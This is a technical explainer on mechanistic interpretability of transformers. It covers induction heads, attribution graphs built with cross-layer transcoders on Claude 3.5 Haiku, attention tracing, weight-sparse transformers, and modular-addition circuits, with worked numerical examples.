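A toy model with a vocabulary of A, B and C shows the steps. The text is A B C A, preceded by a start marker, and the model has to predict the next token. Each position's residual stream has three numbers for the current token and three that start at zero.

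The first-layer head always looks at the previous position. Its OV matrix copies that position's current-token numbers into the empty slots. After the first layer, the residual stream is:

| Position | Current token | Previous token |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

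The position of B now carries the mark "after A". The second-layer head, which is the induction head, uses the previous-token numbers as keys and 6 times the current-token numbers as queries. The query at the final A is (6, 0, 0). Multiplied by the five keys, it gives scores of 0, 0, 6, 0 and 0, so B's share of the attention is

$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + 4e^0} = \frac{403.4}{407.4} \approx 0.99$$

The head's OV matrix copies the current-token numbers at the chosen position and multiplies them by 5 on the way to the logits. B's logit rises by 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, while the logits of A and C barely change. If the model has no other preference among the three tokens, the probability of B rises from 33 percent to about 99 percent.

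Ablating the first head breaks the circuit. The keys all become zero, so the final A attends equally to all five positions. The two As add 2 to A's logit, and B and C get 1 each. The probability of B is now 21 percent, worse than guessing. Someone who looked only at attention patterns would probably miss this dependence, because the first head only attends to the previous position.

The toy model's weights do not encode which tokens tend to follow which. The same circuit would complete C A B C with A, so it can repeat sequences that never occurred in training.

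### Finding the circuit in a trained model

To find out which heads of a trained two-layer model work together, Elhage and colleagues multiplied their matrices. For K-composition, they calculated

$$\frac{\lVert W^{h_2}_{QK} W^{h_1}_{OV} \rVert}{\lVert W^{h_2}_{QK} \rVert\, \lVert W^{h_1}_{OV} \rVert}$$

where $\lVert W \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is large if the second head uses the directions that the first head adds to. They subtracted the value they would expect from random matrices. What remained was K-composition between a single first-layer head, which mostly looked at the previous token, and several heads in the second layer.

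A bug made the software calculate the wrong quantity for this measurement, one that happened to respond strongly to induction and filter out other kinds of composition. In the corrected version, the previous-token head mattered as much as before, but two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens. The real circuit is therefore somewhat larger than the pair of heads in the toy example.

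The description of the circuit can be tested without relying on the measure. First, the heads should work on random text. When Elhage and colleagues repeated a random sequence of tokens three times, the second-layer heads attended to the token that had come next in the earlier copy. Knowledge of which words usually follow each other could not produce this. Second, both tables of an induction head should have mostly positive eigenvalues, because the QK table has to match a token with itself and the OV table has to copy. All the induction heads met this prediction. The researchers had selected the heads for their strong K-composition, but that did not guarantee the result, because a strong connection could also have had negative eigenvalues.

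They also checked whether they could ignore the paths through two heads in the formula for the logits. Because a path is not an activation that can be set to zero, they ran the model several times with the attention patterns fixed, each time replacing the heads' outputs with those saved from the previous run. This limits how many heads a path can pass through. The two-head paths contributed little to the predictions, so V-composition was unimportant in this model. The test did not affect K-composition, which acts through the attention patterns, because these were held fixed.

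### From small models to large ones

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) investigated whether induction heads, besides helping models repeat names, account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They measured in-context learning as the difference between the model's loss on the 50th token and on the 500th. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. They analysed 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

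MLP layers made it impossible to trace the circuit through the weights of the large models, so Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token and raise that token's logit, but it can do so by any mechanism.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports how much in-context learning remained when heads were ablated one at a time in small models of one to six layers. In models with only attention layers, almost all of it seemed to come from the induction heads. Ablating most other heads increased the in-context learning score. A plausible explanation is that a model that has become worse at ordinary prediction has more left to gain from earlier text. The score is therefore an imperfect measure of what a head contributes.

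Another experiment changed the architecture. Olsson and colleagues let each head mix the key at a position with the key before it:

$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns $s$, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. In the toy example, B's key would now include A's key automatically, so the previous-token head would be unnecessary. If induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning, a one-layer model with mixed keys should be able to improve too. One-layer models with mixed keys did improve, while ordinary one-layer models did not, and two-layer models with mixed keys improved earlier than usual. This is stronger evidence than ablation in one respect, because the researchers had derived the prediction from the mechanism.

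For the large models, the main evidence is timing. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The in-context learning score rose from less than 0.15 to roughly 0.4, at which point the typical probability of the correct token was about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump.

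Other mechanisms that need two attention layers could have formed at the same time. Olsson and colleagues consider this the most convincing alternative, since large models have more heads to spare for other kinds of composition. They had only one training run per model and 14 or 15 snapshots of each large one, and they did not ablate heads in the large models because of the cost. They graded their evidence as follows:

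| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"Medium" seems generous for the last entry. Two things appearing together is weak evidence of how much one explains the other, and the heads' share could also change later in training while the total stays the same.

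Some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model can do more than copy. One that passed the test on random tokens also helped to translate between English, French and German by attending to the word whose translation should come next. Another put about 65 percent of its attention on the correct earlier examples of a pattern, such as a month followed by an animal. Olsson and colleagues suggest that such heads match similar meanings, while simpler ones match identical tokens. They could not trace the mechanism, and they selected too few heads to show how common this behavior is.

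### One behaviour, two circuits

Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence that GPT-2 can produce induction in a different way. One head attends to earlier copies of the current token and copies their position in the text. A later head shifts this position forward by one and attends to the token there. In the toy example, the first head would copy "position 1" from the first A to the final A, and the later head would shift it to "position 2" and attend to B. This is Q-composition, because the first head's output changes the later head's query.

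The difference comes from how the architectures handle position. GPT-2 adds position information to the residual stream, where heads can copy it. The Anthropic models supply it only when a head calculates its queries and keys, so they cannot use the position-based circuit. Both architectures can therefore show induction, but they may use different circuits for it. A study that used only the test on random tokens would not distinguish between these circuits.

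*What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* (2024) examines how induction heads form, including why a model has more than one, how they depend on each other and why they appear so suddenly. Its method, which Sawant and Krejčí describe in their review, is clamping. Experimenters hold chosen activations fixed during training to see how the rest of the circuit develops when one part is already in place. The paper divides the formation of an induction head into three sub-circuits, which adds detail to the original account without overturning it. Barez and colleagues similarly describe the mechanism in larger models as more complex but the same in principle, with earlier layers passing information between positions and later layers using it to find a match.

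### The six conditions and the missing MLP layers

Two of the six conditions for circuit analysis hold in a transformer much as they do in InceptionV1. Activations are numbers at definite places in the network, and the computation for each new token runs through the layers once, without loops.

In an attention head, the condition that a fixed weight links two features does not hold in its simple form. Splitting the head into QK and OV parts recovers most of what a fixed weight offered, but it requires a second kind of table whose entries describe pairs of tokens.

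Gradients exist but are less helpful, both because text is hard to optimize and because the gradient is small when a head puts nearly all its attention on one token. The gradient of an attention fraction $a$ with respect to its own score is $a(1-a)$, which is at most 0.25. For the toy induction head, it is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. Elhage and colleagues warn that a gradient-based method for rating tokens could therefore give little credit to the first A, although the head would not have attended to B without it.

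Interventions can also have side effects. Layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before each layer uses it, so ablating one head slightly rescales the contributions of all the others. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads delete information that earlier layers added. Ablating one of these heads would leave later layers with information they normally never receive.

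The remaining condition is that features are directions an analyst can find. The framework avoids having to find them by tracing every path from token to token, which works only if nothing nonlinear lies along the path. In MLP layers, each neuron applies the nonlinear function GeLU to its input, so an analyst cannot multiply the matrices before and after it into one. Elhage and colleagues saw no alternative to studying the neurons themselves, as in InceptionV1.

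Elhage and colleagues had little success interpreting MLP neurons. Neurons about 5 percent of the way through a model often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings, but the researchers could not explain most others and suspected that superposition was the cause. MLP layers contain two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads also exchange information with them, so the researchers estimated that their framework could explain less than the remaining third.

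## Attribution graphs in large language models

In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on a way to trace circuits through MLP layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described the method and tested it mainly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model.

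To build an attribution graph, researchers train a second, more readable network to imitate the model's MLP layers. They then calculate how much each feature of this network contributed to later features and to the output for a given prompt.

### Transcoders

An SAE splits an activation vector into features but leaves the MLP's computation unexplained. A transcoder is built similarly, but it predicts the MLP's output from its input. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ is the output of that layer's MLP, a transcoder for the layer computes

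$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{enc}\, x^\ell) \qquad\qquad \hat{y}^\ell = W^\ell_{dec}\, a^\ell$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise gives zero. Each entry of $a^\ell$ is the activation of one feature. The feature's row in $W_{enc}$ determines what activates it, and its column in $W_{dec}$ is the vector it adds to the output. The nonlinearity is now inside each feature, so the path from one feature to the next goes through the residual stream and the attention heads without passing through MLP neurons.

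Models often amplify the same information in layer after layer, which makes the graphs longer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the MLP output of their own layer and of every later one:

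$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{dec}\, a^{\ell'}$$

This version reduced the Copenhagen chain to features in layer 1. Training minimises the reconstruction error over all layers plus a penalty on active features:

$$L = \sum_\ell \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell,\, i} \tanh\left(c\, \lVert W^\ell_{dec,i} \rVert\, a^\ell_i\right)$$

Here $W^\ell_{dec,i}$ contains all the output vectors of feature $i$, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty rises by less than $0.005\lambda$ when the quantity in brackets grows from 3 to 4, whereas an L1 penalty would rise by $\lambda$. The tanh penalty should therefore cause less underestimation of strong features than an L1 penalty does.

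The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7 percent.

### Building the graph

Replacing every MLP layer with the transcoder's reconstruction gives a complete replacement model. Its errors accumulate from layer to layer, so Ameisen and colleagues make three changes before they analyse a prompt. They hold the attention patterns fixed, as in the analysis of small transformers, and also fix the layer normalisation denominators. At each layer and position, they then add a constant called an error node, equal to the true MLP output minus the reconstruction.

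The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on the prompt it was built for. The error nodes guarantee this agreement, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

With attention and normalisation fixed, everything between two features is linear. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

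where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the paths from the source's output vectors to the target's input weights.

For example, with invented numbers, suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and adds 4 × (1, 0) to the residual stream at the word "Dallas". A head at the last position gives that word half its attention, and the head's OV matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so (0, 2) arrives at the last position. If a "Texas" feature there has input weights (1, 3), "Dallas" contributes 2 × 3 = 6. If the token embeddings contribute another 1 and an error node contributes −2, the total is 5, which is the activation of "Texas" if its threshold is below 5. Without "Dallas", the total would be −1 and "Texas" would be inactive.

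Even a short prompt can give millions of such edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that those entering each node add up to 1. In the example, "Texas" gets 0.67 of its input from "Dallas", 0.11 from the embeddings and 0.22 from the error node. If $A$ is the table of these fractions, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of all lengths, is

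$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose the output "Austin" gets 0.6 of its input from "Texas" and 0.4 directly from "Dallas". The total influence of "Dallas" is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.8, and the error node's is 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.13. The sum is finite because the graph has no loops.

By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. In one graph of how the 18-layer model completes an acronym, 55 nodes remained. The researchers then manually group features with similar roles into "supernodes".

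### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence or first worked out that the state is Texas. In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features contribute to "Texas" features, which contribute to features that promote the output "Austin". A second path leads from the word "capital" through features that promote the names of capitals in general. Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that operates alongside the two-step one.

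Researchers tested the graph by changing features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "Austin" features but hardly affected those for capitals in general. With the "Dallas" features suppressed, the model named the capitals of other states. When the researchers suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model gave completions that were not capitals.

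The strongest test used a second prompt, which asked about Oakland instead of Dallas. The researchers inserted the "California" features from that prompt into the run on the Dallas prompt and suppressed the "Texas" features. The model then answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce. Swaps with places that are not US states sometimes worked too, but needed stronger activations.

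The researchers also used the method to study how Haiku continues a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and Haiku ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme at the end of the line. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the last word only when done at the line break. The researchers found such planned words in about half the poems they examined.

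### How the models add 36 and 59

Addition allows a more complete check, because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and record which sums activate each feature. For "calc: 36+59=", the graph of Haiku contains three main paths. One computes the last digit through a feature for "6 plus 9", which promotes numbers that end in 5. The other two estimate the sum at around 92, one with low precision and the other with moderate precision. Together, the three paths promote 95.

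A feature for "6 plus 9" is necessary because a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. Suppose a feature's input for the numbers $x$ and $y$ is $g(x) + h(y)$. Then

$$[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]$$

A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Therefore, no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, and the model needs intermediate features that respond to particular pairs.

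Ameisen and colleagues found that disrupting Haiku's computation of the last digit left its estimate of the sum's size mostly intact, and vice versa. The specific wrong answers are less reliable evidence, and the researchers warn against reading much into their patterns. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, Haiku answered 98. The tens digit was unchanged, and the final 8 would fit the model having added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But when they suppressed the features for a final 9, Haiku answered 91, where the same logic predicts 92.

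The 18-layer model has similar families of features, but they are less precise. It answers 98.6 percent of these sums correctly, while Haiku answers all of them correctly. This is modest evidence that the findings transfer between two transformers from the same company.

The work on addition also showed that feature labels can be unreliable. Judging only from examples of text, the researchers mistook the "6 plus 9" feature for one that detects sums ending in 5. They could correct this by checking every sum, but there is no complete list of inputs to check for a feature like "harmful request".

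### How closely the substitute matches the model

The simplest test of fidelity uses the full replacement model, without error nodes. On a varied set of prompts, its most likely next token matched that of the 18-layer model 50 percent of the time. The test included only tokens that the 18-layer model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, which made it harder by removing trivial cases.

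Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports that a substitute for GPT-2 Small with about 590,000 features, 79 of them active per token, reached a token accuracy of 59 percent. The post describes no similar filter, so the two figures may not be comparable. Either way, a substitute that disagrees with the original on about 40 to 50 percent of predictions is a rough copy, and the error nodes hide this in the attribution graphs.

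Even a perfect match would not show that the substitute computes its output in the same way as the original model. Barez and colleagues call this problem proxy fidelity and list it among the field's open problems. The Copenhagen example shows how the mechanisms can differ. In the graph with a transcoder for each layer, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder removes this exchange, which makes its graph easier to read, but if the exchange also happens in the original model, the simpler graph is wrong.

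Ameisen and colleagues measured the difference by removing each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and recording the effect on later features in the original model. The effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. In another test, they made the same change to the original model and to the local replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes in activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions. The agreement became much worse over further layers, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse than smaller ones.

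The case studies are less independent of the method than they seem. When researchers suppress a feature, its direct effect on the next feature follows almost automatically from how they calculate the edge, so only the effects further along the chain test the graph. The researchers often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero did not change the output enough, and in the acronym study they chose the range of layers with the largest effect. Swapping Texas for California is more convincing because they could check the model's answer.

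Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. In one failure, the prompt used scrambled spelling to disguise a request for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even though a feature's inactivity can explain the output. Familiar names suppress Haiku's "can't answer" features, and to find those features the researchers had to compare a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the invented Michael Batkin.

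### Comparing years in GPT-2

Goodfire tested the method on a task whose mechanism researchers already partly understood. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had identified MLP neurons that raise the logits of later years and lower those of earlier ones, depending on the year in the prompt.

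The transcoder's most influential features partly matched this account. In ordinary text, one of them was most active just before the larger years in a list of dates, and once before a date in Roman numerals. But when Goodfire varied the year in the prompt, this feature promoted large numbers whatever the year was. After 1790, it could still promote 62. Other features were extremely narrow, with one contributing only when the year was 1711 and another only for years from 1706 to 1714.

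Goodfire also found a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones. In other text, the same feature responds just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons" or "right or wrong". Goodfire interprets the feature as a general one for opposites, but selected this example by hand.

Goodfire's replication of the 2023 study found relevant features with much less experimental work, but the mechanism looked less clean. The features were narrow, which may mean that GPT-2 uses many special cases, or that the transcoder divides one general comparison among several features, as happens with feature splitting in SAEs. Goodfire suggests that some of the difference could also come from its selecting features from a single prompt, while the 2023 study combined many prompts.

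### Explaining where attention goes

Haiku uses an induction circuit to complete "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the attribution graph, "Sally" features at the first mention contribute directly to the output "Sally". Because the researchers held attention fixed, the graph does not explain why the model attended to that word, a question that the analysis of two-layer models had answered. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that missing attention made some of their graphs "essentially useless".

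Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. A head's attention score is $x_q^T W_{QK}\, x_k$, where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual streams at the current and the earlier position. If $x_q$ is approximately a sum of features $u_i$ with activations $a_i$, and $x_k$ a sum of features $v_j$ with activations $b_j$, the score becomes

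$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; u_i^T W_{QK}\, v_j$$

plus terms for biases and errors. Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, so the researchers sort them by size.

At the second "Aunt" in the example, the heads that carried "Sally" forward seemed to combine two heuristics, attending to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name from the keys of 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted names common for aunts instead. The mechanism resembles the induction circuit in small models, in that an earlier head marks "Sally" as the word after "Aunt". But in Haiku, the heads match broader categories as well as particular words.

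In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the relevant heads attended to a "correct answer" feature on the option "1945". Moving this feature to another option shifted the model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues had suspected such a mechanism but could not test it with their original graphs.

The number of possible routes through attention heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Kamath and colleagues therefore replaced the transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. This reintroduces the original MLPs, and contributions through them are no longer linear. The method also explains each position's attention score separately, although softmax makes each position's weight depend on the scores of all the others. To explain why a head attended to one word, an analyst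 may have to work out by hand what lowered the scores of the other words.

Other researchers look for low-dimensional subspaces instead of pairs of SAE features. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify small sets of directions through which earlier parts of the model cause a head to attend to a particular token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds such subspaces for categories of meaning and for information that links related items in a text. It also uses an error term to measure how much of the attention score the subspaces leave unexplained. Its abstract nevertheless says the field lacks tools to explain why a model attends to a given token.

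In May 2026, Anthropic also published an interactive viewer for attention heads. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compares the viewer to feature visualization because it helps an analyst see what a head does across a wide range of text.

### Beyond a single prompt

An attribution graph describes how a model processes one prompt, unlike a curve circuit in InceptionV1, which describes how the network processes any image. But part of each edge in the graph is the same for every prompt. If feature $s$ connects directly to feature $t$ through the residual stream, without attention, the weight between them is the dot product of $t$'s input weights with the sum of the vectors that $s$ adds in the layers before $t$. Ameisen and colleagues call this a virtual weight.

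Most virtual weights are hard to interpret. Millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has some overlap. Two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them that never affects the model's behaviour. To filter out such interference, the researchers multiply the virtual weight $V_{st}$ by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

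$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large body of text. If two features are never active together, the result is zero no matter how large the weight. But a feature that reliably suppresses another is also never active with it, so this filter removes inhibitory weights too. In the toy example of the car neuron, it would discard the weight of −2 from fur if fur always kept the neuron inactive.

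Restricting the analysis to one task worked better. Most of the virtual weights between features active on addition prompts made sense. For example, the features for "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8" both promote features for numbers that end in 5. This comes closest to the circuits researchers read from InceptionV1, but it covers a small domain and leaves out connections through attention.

### A new substitute for each model

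Circuit diagrams of InceptionV1 show the network's own weights, except where analysts multiplied two layers together. The weights in an attribution graph come partly from a transcoder, so a different transcoder would give a different graph. Ameisen and colleagues saw this when they collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". No single feature was active on all twelve, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew.

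Researchers have to train a new transcoder for each model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of the open model Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI. For the 9-billion-parameter version and a transcoder with 5 million features, they estimate about 3,800 hours.

The procedure transfers easily between transformers. Goodfire wrote its own version for GPT-2, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a library that generates graphs for popular open models. The library works only on models that already have trained transcoders. The transcoder equations don't depend on attention, but the step that makes the graph linear does. That step works because a head with a fixed attention pattern only copies and adds. Another architecture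 would need its own way to make the connections between positions linear.

### Training a network to be readable

Researchers can train a network with fewer connections instead of building a substitute for one that is hard to read. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers trained so that most of their weights are exactly zero. When a neuron has only a few inputs and outputs, an analyst has few connections to explain. Sparse weights also made the activations in the residual stream sparser.

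The OpenAI researchers compared these sparse models with ordinary, dense ones on a set of simple tasks. For each task, they removed as much of each model as they could while it still performed the task. The remaining circuits were on average about 16 times smaller in the sparse model than in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary text. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were both sufficient and necessary for these tasks.

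The comparison matches models by loss, so it does not show how much extra size or training a sparse model needs to reach that loss. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), describes the sparse models as retaining "some language modeling capability", which is far less than a production model has. The tradeoff matters because the simplest way to use this approach is to deploy the sparse model itself, and few developers would accept a much weaker model.

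For existing dense models, the OpenAI researchers propose bridges, which are linear maps between the activations of a dense model and those of a sparse one. They train the sparse model and the bridges together so that text can pass through a mixture of sparse and dense layers and still lead to good predictions. An experimenter could then find a feature in the sparse model and change the corresponding activations in the dense one. But the sparse model is another substitute, which raises the same doubt about whether it computes its answers in the same way as the original.

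The 2026 follow-up examines single weights, the smallest unit that circuit analysis could explain. It tests a sparse model trained on computer code, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70m. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had individual explanations, far more than in the dense models. But a weight can play a different role in each of several circuits, so an explanation that fits one kind of text may fail on another.

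## Modular addition learned by different architectures

When Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the last digit of 36 + 59, it adds 6 and 9 and keeps the remainder after division by 10. This is addition modulo 10. Researchers use the same task, usually with a prime modulus instead of 10, to test whether different networks learn the same algorithm. The network receives two whole numbers, $a$ and $b$, and has to output the remainder when $a + b$ is divided by the modulus. Researchers can test every possible pair, and many architectures learn the task perfectly.

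### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible input pairs. The network memorised these first and began to answer the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

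The trained network treats numbers as angles. For a modulus $p$ and a whole number $k$, called the frequency, it represents $a$ by the cosine and sine of $w a$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$. It then adds the two angles:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

A clock face is a small example, with $p = 12$ and $k = 1$, so each hour is 30 degrees. The number 4 becomes 120 degrees, or (−0.5, 0.87), and 11 becomes 330 degrees, or (0.87, −0.5). The first formula gives (−0.5)(0.87) − (0.87)(−0.5) = 0, and the second gives (0.87)(0.87) + (−0.5)(−0.5) ≈ 1. The point (0, 1) lies at 90 degrees, which is the angle for 3, and 4 + 11 is 3 modulo 12.

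To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. In the example, the correct answer, 3, scores 1, but 2 and 4 each score 0.87. With 113 numbers, a single frequency would separate the correct answer from the next-highest scores by only 0.0015, so the network adds the scores from several frequencies. On the clock, adding the scores for $k = 5$ gives the correct answer a total of 2, while no other answer totals more than 1.

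The network that Nanda and colleagues studied mainly used five frequencies. They found ten directions in its MLP layer, a cosine and a sine direction for each frequency. The cosine and sine of the summed angle explained between 93 and 98 percent of the variance along these directions. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the predictions worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70 percent. When they kept only the MLP activity outside the ten directions, the network did worse than random guessing.

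### The pizza variant

The formulas for adding angles require the network to multiply cosines and sines. Attention can help with this, because it multiplies what a head copies by a fraction that itself depends on the input. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, tested what happens without this ability. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and replaced each attention matrix $M$ with

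$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J$$

where every entry of $J$ is 1. At $\alpha = 1$, attention works normally. At $\alpha = 0$, it no longer depends on the input, so the layer can only add the two embeddings together.

Zhong and colleagues called the rotation algorithm the Clock and the alternative they found the Pizza, because it uses points inside the circle. The midpoint of the two embeddings is

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

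On a clock face, 4 and 11 add up to 3, and their midpoint is (0.18, 0.18), at 45 degrees. The numbers 6 and 9 also add up to 3, and their midpoint is (−0.5, −0.5), at 225 degrees. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. Doubling either angle gives 90 degrees, the angle for 3.

A network can double an angle approximately with absolute values, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, as the paired Gabor filters in InceptionV1 do. In a simple version of the algorithm, the midpoint $(x, y)$ becomes

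$$\left(|x| - |y|,\ \frac{|x+y| - |x-y|}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

For 4 and 11, this gives (0, 0.26), which points to 3. For 6 and 9, it gives (0, 0.71), a longer vector in the same direction. The trained networks' circuits were more complicated versions of this one.

The pizza algorithm fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 4 and 10, although the two sums differ. In general, the score for a candidate $c$ has an extra factor that depends on the distance between the inputs:

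$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The pizza formula predicts which pairs a network will get wrong. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of embeddings in a network with constant attention, its overall accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, and it got every pair wrong for particular values of $a - b$. The pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in its scores, compared with 75 percent for the rotation formula. With three circles, each of which fails at different values of $a - b$, accuracy was 91.4 percent. A network with normal attention answered every pair correctly with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on $a - b$ even with one.

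As $\alpha$ increased, the trained networks switched from pizza to rotation over a narrow range, and wider networks switched at higher values of $\alpha$. But both algorithms require the numbers to form circles, and only about 34 percent of the one-layer transformers had sufficiently clean circles, compared with between 6 and 12 percent of transformers with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues saw lines and three-dimensional curves in other networks but left the algorithms of those networks for future work.

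### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the two algorithms are versions of a single algorithm. They compared it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can be used to identify a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the two sets have only one number in common in that range.

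A prime modulus has no factors to use in this way, but McCracken and colleagues propose that networks approximate the method. The neurons for one frequency narrow the answer to numbers near each other on that frequency's circle, and several frequencies together single out the correct one.

They also calculated how many frequencies this takes. Suppose that a network adds up cosine scores for $m$ random frequencies. With probability at least $\rho$, the correct answer beats every other by more than a fraction $\delta$ of its own score if

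$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

where $n$ is the modulus. For a probability of one half and a margin of 10 percent, 4 frequencies are enough for $n = 113$, and 12 are enough for $n$ = 1,000,000. The number of frequencies in trained MLPs and in both kinds of transformer did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

In all these architectures, the input to most first-layer neurons was close to a wave in $a$ plus a wave of the same frequency in $b$. Replacing these inputs with exact waves usually left accuracy at 100 percent. But one-layer MLPs without trainable embeddings use every available frequency (29 for a modulus of 59). McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding embeddings or a second layer reduces the number of frequencies so much.

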